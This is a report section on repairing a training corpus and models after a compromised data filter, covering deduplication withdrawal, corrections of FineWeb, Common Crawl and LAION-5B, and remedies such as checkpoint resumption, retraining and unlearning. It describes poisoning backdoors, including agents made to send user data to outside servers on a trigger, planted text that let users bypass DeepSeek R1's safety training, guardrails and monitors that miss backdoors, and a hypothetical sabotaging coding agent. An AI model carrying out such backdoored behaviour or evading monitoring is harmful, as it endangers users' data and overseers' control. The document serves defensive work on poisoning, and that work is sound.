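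Newer tools make it easier to remove a dataset. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a deduplication system that the AI company Zyphra has used on more than 30 billion documents. The system stores fingerprints in files labelled with the dataset they came from and compares each new dataset with all earlier ones. When a new document matches an older one, the system drops the document but keeps its fingerprint. If Zyphra later withdraws the older dataset, the index still covers the text, and Zyphra doesn't have to reprocess all the later datasets. Yang and colleagues point out that a Bloom filter, a compact structure that other tools use for the same purpose, cannot cleanly remove one dataset's share.

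The withdrawal repairs only the index. Documents that the system dropped from later datasets are still missing from the text files, and the team has to add them back from its stored input. The system can withdraw only whole datasets, so it wouldn't suit a list of 4 million scattered documents. A team could instead treat the output of each scoring run as a separate dataset, then withdraw run 17 and add the corrected output of run 61. The system took 1.75 hours to index a billion documents in one process, not counting the time to calculate fingerprints, so 301 million should take about half an hour.

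#### Percentile thresholds

When a pipeline keeps a fixed share of its documents, a bad model also affects documents it never scored. Godey and colleagues, for instance, selected the top 10% of their English documents by score across the whole dataset. Suppose the team in the example had done the same and kept the top 1 billion of its 10 billion documents. If inflated scores let in 330 million documents from run 17 instead of 300 million, the extra 30 million would have displaced the same number from the other 7 billion. The displaced documents had correct scores, and none of them appears in the list of documents from run 17.

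The team can find them by replacing run 17's scores with run 61's and recalculating the cut-off over all 10 billion documents. This requires sorting the scores but no GPU time, and it works only if the team has stored scores for rejected documents throughout the corpus. If the pipeline ranks pages by topic and repeats the best ones, as Olmo 3's does, the new ranking also changes how many copies of a page the model is trained on.

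#### Mixing weights and later filters

Developers often choose the proportions of web text, code and other sources by training small models on different mixtures. If some of that text came through a bad filter, the chosen proportions may be slightly wrong for the corrected corpus. *Olmix* (2026) tested recalculating only the proportions of the affected parts after a dataset changes and reusing the rest, which takes less compute than repeating all the experiments. The parts are not always independent. When the researchers added a collection of code, they also had to reconsider the share of web pages about software development. For a correction that replaces less than 1% of the documents, keeping the old proportions is probably reasonable, provided the team says so in the list of changes.

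Other filters may have been trained on the affected data. If a team used documents from run 17 as examples of good text to train a second classifier, that classifier needs new training data and a new scoring run. Its new decisions may then change deduplication and cut-offs again, so the team should correct each model before the models that depend on it.

It could instead just patch the corpus, removing the 4 million documents and adding whatever remains of the 5 million after deduplication. A patch is quick and its effects are easy to list. A full rebuild removes more of the damage, but if the pipeline's code has changed since March, rebuilding with the new code mixes the correction with unrelated changes. For a corpus in active use, it makes sense to patch immediately, then rebuild with the recorded code commit before the next large training run.

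### Corrections of public corpora

FineWeb's version history includes two repairs after processing faults. Hugging Face released the dataset on 21 April 2024, and on 31 May it replaced 11 of the crawls because of a fault in deduplication. The corrected crawls were larger, and a user, kimcando, asked why better deduplication had not made them smaller. A maintainer explained that the pipeline had lost track of which file was which between two steps, so it had removed the right number of documents but the wrong ones. The documents in the largest groups of duplicates are shorter than average, so removing them instead of the others left more text. A check that only counted the removed documents would have missed the fault. The fault did not affect FineWeb-Edu, because Hugging Face had applied the educational filter to the corrected version.

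The second repair, in January 2025, added missing documents to FineWeb-Edu. It also added about 400 billion tokens from nine crawls to FineWeb itself. For both repairs, the Hugging Face changelog names the crawls but not the documents, so a user has to compare versions to find out what changed. Earlier versions remain available as branches, but a commit pinned on one of these branches may not last as long as the branch itself. Hugging Face's *CC-MAIN-2018-39*, the history of one folder in the dataset, shows that the company compressed the v1.4.0 branch into a single commit.

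Common Crawl's *Some 2–Level CCTLDs Excluded* reports that a wrong setting blocked 23 groups of web addresses, including those ending in co.uk, com.au and co.jp, from 22 September 2022 until the organization corrected it on 27 October 2023. The loss cannot be fully reversed because the crawler never fetched the missing pages, so there was no rejected text to restore. Later crawls can collect the pages that still exist, but not as they were in 2022. In May 2024, Hugging Face reprocessed crawls that included all those from the affected period, but better deduplication could not recover the missing pages.

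Common Crawl's *Errata*, a list of known problems, records that until November 2016 the crawl's software did not correctly convert pages in some older character encodings to plain text. The archive still had the original pages, so anyone could repair the fault by extracting the text again with a better program.

The most thorough public correction was made to LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.8 billion links to images with captions. On 19 December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse material, which the dataset's filters had missed. LAION, the German non-profit that made the dataset, withdrew it at once and told users to delete or clean their copies (LAION, 2024). Child-protection organizations then gave LAION about 16 million hashes of known images and web addresses. LAION had hashed its own entries in March 2023 as a defence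 against poisoning, so it could compare the two lists without opening any links. It found 2,236 matches, many of which were probably dead links.

LAION released the corrected dataset on 30 August 2024. Almost all of the 2,236 matches had safety scores above 0.99, so LAION set a cut-off of 0.95 and combined it with a keyword filter. This removed about 65 million entries, and a stricter version left out 176 million. As with the 4 million documents in the invented example, LAION accepted losing many harmless entries to be more certain of removing the bad ones.

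None of these corrections followed a deliberate attack on a filter, and there appears to be no public case of a deliberately compromised filter changing a training corpus. The known attacks plant text that uncompromised filters let through. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 model learned from that text, and users could then bypass the model's safety training.

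The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because most developers publish too little about their corpora for an outsider to notice such an attack, and the developers themselves may not look. Common Crawl took 13 months to find a fault that nobody was trying to hide. The lack of known cases also means that no one has publicly tested the full procedure against a real attacker, who might have altered the records or planted text that the clean filter also accepts.

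### Publishing the changes

The corrected corpus needs a new version number and a list of changes that other people can use without asking the team. For the invented example, the list might contain:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.1, replaces 2.0 |
| Cause | Compromised filter in scoring run 17, with the digest of the bad file |
| Affected input | 3 billion documents, with the names of the crawls |
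| Removed | Identifiers of 4 million documents |
| Restored | Identifiers of those among the 5 million that remained after deduplication |
| Indirect changes | Documents that entered or left because of deduplication or a new cut-off |
| Not corrected | Mixing proportions, and rejected pages that the team could not recover |

The identifiers of all 9 million documents take only 144 MB at 16 bytes each. Anyone who has built another dataset from version 2.0 can use them to correct it without downloading the corpus again. LAION similarly suggests that users with datasets derived from LAION-5B compare their copy with the new version and remove the entries that are no longer there. The new version also omits tens of millions of harmless entries, so the comparison does not show which few links were illegal. Publishing all 4 million removed documents as one list likewise avoids revealing to the attacker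 which planted documents the team has recognized.

People who downloaded the old version may never look at the page for the new one, so Common Crawl (2024) adds each known fault to the original announcements of the affected crawls as well as to its central list. Most entries in that list give the first and last crawl affected. A company with a private corpus can do the same in its internal catalogue and notify every team whose jobs have read version 2.0.

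The old version should remain available to investigators, who need it to reconstruct what a model learned from. Leaving the old version public after a deduplication fault, as Hugging Face did, does little harm. But if it contains planted documents, a script that still names version 2.0 would keep training models on them, so the team should restrict access and make ordinary requests fail with a message that points to the correction.

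## What can be done for models already trained on the affected corpus

Blocking version 2.0 keeps it out of new training runs but doesn't change models already trained on it. The team has to find out which of those models were trained on any of the affected documents, and how early in training those documents appeared.

### Finding out what a model read

The team can use the dates in the run records to rule out some models, because a model that finished training before run 17 began cannot have learned from its output. For the rest, the team needs a training-batch record, which lists the documents used at each training step (one update of the weights, based on one batch of text). The corpus version alone does not show which documents were used or how often, because training may stop before it reaches every document or may repeat some of them.

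If the 4 million removed documents are in a table called `removed`, one query gives the first affected step and the number of times the model read an affected document:

```sql
SELECT MIN(b.step), COUNT(*)
FROM batches AS b
JOIN removed AS r ON r.doc_id = b.doc_id;
```

Suppose the whole corpus has 1 billion documents. With a 16-byte identifier and a 4-byte step number for each, the record takes up 20 GB and costs 50 cents a month at the storage price used earlier. A team without this record can sometimes recompute the order of the training data from the random seed, the file list and the exact code. This is less reliable, because engineers restart runs and may skip batches that disrupt training.

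The search should also cover models that someone fine-tuned from an affected model or trained on its output.

### What each response costs

Suppose the original training run took 1 million GPU hours. The team has four ways to repair the model:

| Response | GPU hours | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch on the corrected corpus | 1 million | The listed documents cannot influence the new model |
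| Resume from the last checkpoint before the first affected step | 310,000 in the example below, but nearly 1 million if the data was shuffled | The same |
| Train further on clean data | 10,000 for 1% more training | Little, if the team does not know what behaviour to test for |
| Unlearn the listed documents | 4,000 for one pass over all 4 million | Depends on the method and the attack |

Unlearning cannot teach the model anything from the 5 million documents that the bad filter wrongly dropped, but the other three responses can if the team includes those documents in the new training.

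### Resuming from a clean checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model partway through training, along with the state of the optimizer, the program that updates the weights. Suppose a run had 100,000 steps, the first affected batch came at step 70,000, and the team saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The checkpoint saved after step 70,000 already includes the affected batch, so the team has to return to the one from step 69,000 and repeat 31,000 steps with corrected data. This takes 310,000 GPU hours, 690,000 fewer than retraining from the start. If the team had kept only every tenth checkpoint, it would have to return to step 60,000 and use 400,000 GPU hours.

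*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that automatically removes the influence of chosen documents from a trained model. It logs the document identifiers, random seed and learning rate of every small batch. To remove documents, it finds the first training step that used them, restarts from the latest checkpoint before that step and retrains without them. In tests on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the result was bit-for-bit identical to a separate run that excluded the documents. Each test used one GPU, while large models train on thousands. But a team removing poisoned text only needs a checkpoint that predates the text, not a bit-for-bit match.

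Shuffling is the main obstacle. Most developers mix their documents randomly before training, so affected documents turn up from the beginning. If m affected documents are in random places, they divide the run into m + 1 stretches of equal average length, and the team can save only the first stretch. X gives the share of training that it has to repeat, on average:

**share repeated ≈ m ÷ (m + 1)**

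One affected document means repeating half of the run on average, 20 mean repeating 95.2%, and 250 mean repeating 99.6%. With only five, the chance that all of them fall in the last 30% of training is about 1 in 400. In the invented example, each step reads 10,000 documents, of which about 40 are on the list of 4 million, so the first step is almost certainly affected. When X deleted a random 5% of the documents from the run of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the first deleted document was at step 2, so the repeat saved less than a minute of a 53-minute run.

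Resuming is still practical if the affected documents could only have appeared late in training. Many developers end pretraining with a smaller, more selective mix of data. If run 17 filtered only that mix, the checkpoint from the end of the previous stage is clean. At least those checkpoints are worth keeping. In a common setup, a checkpoint with the optimizer's state takes about 12 bytes per parameter, so one for a model with 70 billion parameters takes 840 GB and costs $21 a month to store.

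### Retraining with an incomplete list

Retraining removes the influence of only the documents on the list. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel (2024) manipulated 1% of the training data of image classifiers, then retrained them without the manipulated data that a defender had identified. Even when the defender had identified 80% of the manipulated data, retraining did not remove the harmful effects.

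Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain that the effect of removing only some of the bad examples depends on how much the examples have in common. If they all share a trigger, the model can relearn it from the few that remain. Randomly mislabelled images have no common pattern, so the ones that remain have little effect on how the model labels other images. The same reasoning should apply to text. If an attacker planted 2,000 documents and the team recognized 80% of them, 400 would remain, which is more than the 250 that were enough for the simplest backdoors.

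The main benefit of provenance at this stage is that the team can use the score records to list every document that only the bad filter accepted, without having to recognize which ones were planted. Planted text that the clean filter also accepts is not on the list and would still be in the data used for retraining.

### Further training on clean data

The simplest remedy to try is more training on clean text, which might remove what the bad documents taught. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested this on agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the agents on data that was 25% or 50% poisoned, so that specific text in the input made an agent send the user's data to an outside server. Then they fine-tuned all the weights again on clean examples.

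In agents that use software tools, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time after further training on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. In agents that browse websites, it worked every time, even after further training on the original data with the malicious examples removed. The agents got better at their ordinary tasks at first, so a team that looked only at task scores would have thought the repair was working. Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. After three passes over 200 clean tasks, one agent's success rate at ordinary tasks had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the backdoor's had only fallen from 99.7% to 99.6%.

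These agents had seen far more poison than a pretraining corpus is likely to contain. The clean training of the tool-using agents also used only one-tenth of the learning rate that implanted the backdoor. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about the effect of a long period of further pretraining. Further training did weaken some of the behaviours that Souly et al. and Graf et al. planted, but a team that doesn't know which behaviour the attacker planted can't confirm that the training worked.

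#### When clean data makes poison stronger

Adding clean data can make a model pick up a trait that it would not learn from the affected data alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told an 8-billion-parameter model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

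The same pattern appeared with a more harmful trait. Models trained on examples of cheating on a task, each with a system prompt that asked for cheating, gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt. When 80% of the training examples were clean and had an ordinary prompt, the figure rose to 15.7%.

The proposed explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the name and the number task, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It attributes German mostly to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show that the task alone does not call for German, which leaves the name. A simple regression model gives the share L of the trait that appears when someone uses the name:

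**L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))**

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The similarity q is 1 if the clean examples are of the same kind as the poisoned ones and 0 if unrelated. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone. Adding 100,000 similar clean lists raises this to 76%, while adding unrelated text leaves it at 3%, regardless of the amount.

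Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean data into the same training run, so they did not show that clean training afterwards strengthens a backdoor. Their language models were small, nearly all the experiments trained only an adapter, and none involved pretraining. The result matters more for how a team tests suspect documents. If a small model trained on the 4 million removed documents alone shows no odd behaviour, those documents may still have created a backdoor in the full model, which was trained on them along with a billion others.

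Research has also found that training a model on clean data afterwards suppressed misalignment on ordinary prompts, but the misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the original training data.

### Unlearning the listed documents

Unlearning methods adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain documents. One common method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse to lower the probability the model assigns to those documents. This can take very little compute. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), processing about 1,000 poisoned examples for a summarization model took 30 to 40 minutes on one GPU.

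The evidence that unlearning methods remove poisoning is weak, even when the list of poisoned examples is complete. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods against several kinds of poisoning in image classifiers and language models. Each method was given every poisoned example and a fairly large computing budget, but none removed every kind of poisoning. The paper concluded that the methods currently offer "limited benefit over retraining".

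When the list is incomplete, the outcome depends even more on whether the method suits the attack. Goel found that one method removed a simple trigger from an image classifier when the defender knew only 10% of the poisoned images. Schoepf and colleagues found that its successor also does well against triggers but fails on random mislabelling. Their own method adds neurons to the network, steers the effects of the bad data into them and then removes them. It was the only one that performed well on all three kinds of corruption they tried, with 10% to 100% of the bad data known. They tested it only on small image classifiers, so it is not yet an option for a language model.

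#### Complete lists and harmless documents

The list from the score records has a serious drawback for unlearning, because if it contains 250 planted documents among 4 million, nearly all of the unlearning would act on harmless text. Leaving harmless documents out of retraining does the model very little harm, but making a finished model unlearn them could damage what it knows about similar text.

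*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to keep unlearning selective. The researchers tried to stop six models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from reciting particular songs and books. When they used a text search to pick the training documents to unlearn, the models could recite, on average, 21.4% fewer passages from the chosen works and 23.4% fewer from works they were supposed to keep. When the researchers unlearned the exact test passages instead, the models almost completely stopped reciting the chosen works, but they also lost other works and, in some cases, general ability. Reciting a song is a different problem from a hidden trigger, but unlearning had these side effects even with a precise list, and a list of 4 million suspects is much less precise.

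#### Using the list to find the trigger

The list may be more useful for finding out what the attacker planted. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with a trigger of three unusual words. To remove a backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts and left the rest of each text unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. This took 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens. A control run on the same kind of text without the trigger left the backdoors working.

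Removing one backdoor sometimes disabled others. In a model with 8 billion parameters, training against the trigger for German also disabled the one for French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. All the triggers had the same form, so the model may have learned to ignore odd groups of three words.

A team that has a list of suspect documents can search them for phrases that appear repeatedly there and almost nowhere else in the corpus. A trigger phrase in 250 of the 4 million removed documents could stand out. If the team finds one, it can test the model with the phrase and train against it. The search would probably miss a trigger that looks like ordinary text, such as the file path that Hu and colleagues used. If the attacker only wanted to slant the model's opinions, there is no trigger phrase to find.

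### Keeping the model in use

Few teams will spend another million GPU hours on retraining when the faulty filter may have let in nothing harmful. Keeping the model in use under closer testing is reasonable if the fault was an accident, such as a bug that let in more spam, since ordinary quality tests can measure its effects. It may also be reasonable after a deliberate attack if a replacement trained on the corrected corpus is due soon and the model cannot do much harm in the meantime. A model that drafts text for a person to check is a better candidate for continued use than an agent that runs commands or handles private data.

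Banerjee and Aarne describe a general approach for such cases, called AI control, in which the developer accepts that it may never be certain of a model's integrity and uses real-time monitoring to detect and block harmful actions. They consider the approach seriously underdeveloped.

The results from Boisvert and colleagues are a strong reason not to rely on guardrail models or activity monitoring to protect agents from backdoors. Two guardrail models that checked what the agents read and did reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 94% and 95% in a web-browsing agent, and not at all in a tool-using one. A third defence, which looked for unusual activity inside the model, caught every attack but also flagged 97% to 100% of harmless tasks. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that weak evaluations of unlearning create a "false sense of confidence", so a team should not count an unlearned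 model as repaired just because it passes the usual tests.

Delay can also make the damage harder to undo. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a compromised coding agent that stays in use for nine months before its developer finds out. By then nobody can separate the safe code from the sabotaged code, and companies have to rewrite all of it. A team that keeps a suspect model running should therefore log where its output goes, and should not use it as a judge or generator for the next corpus.
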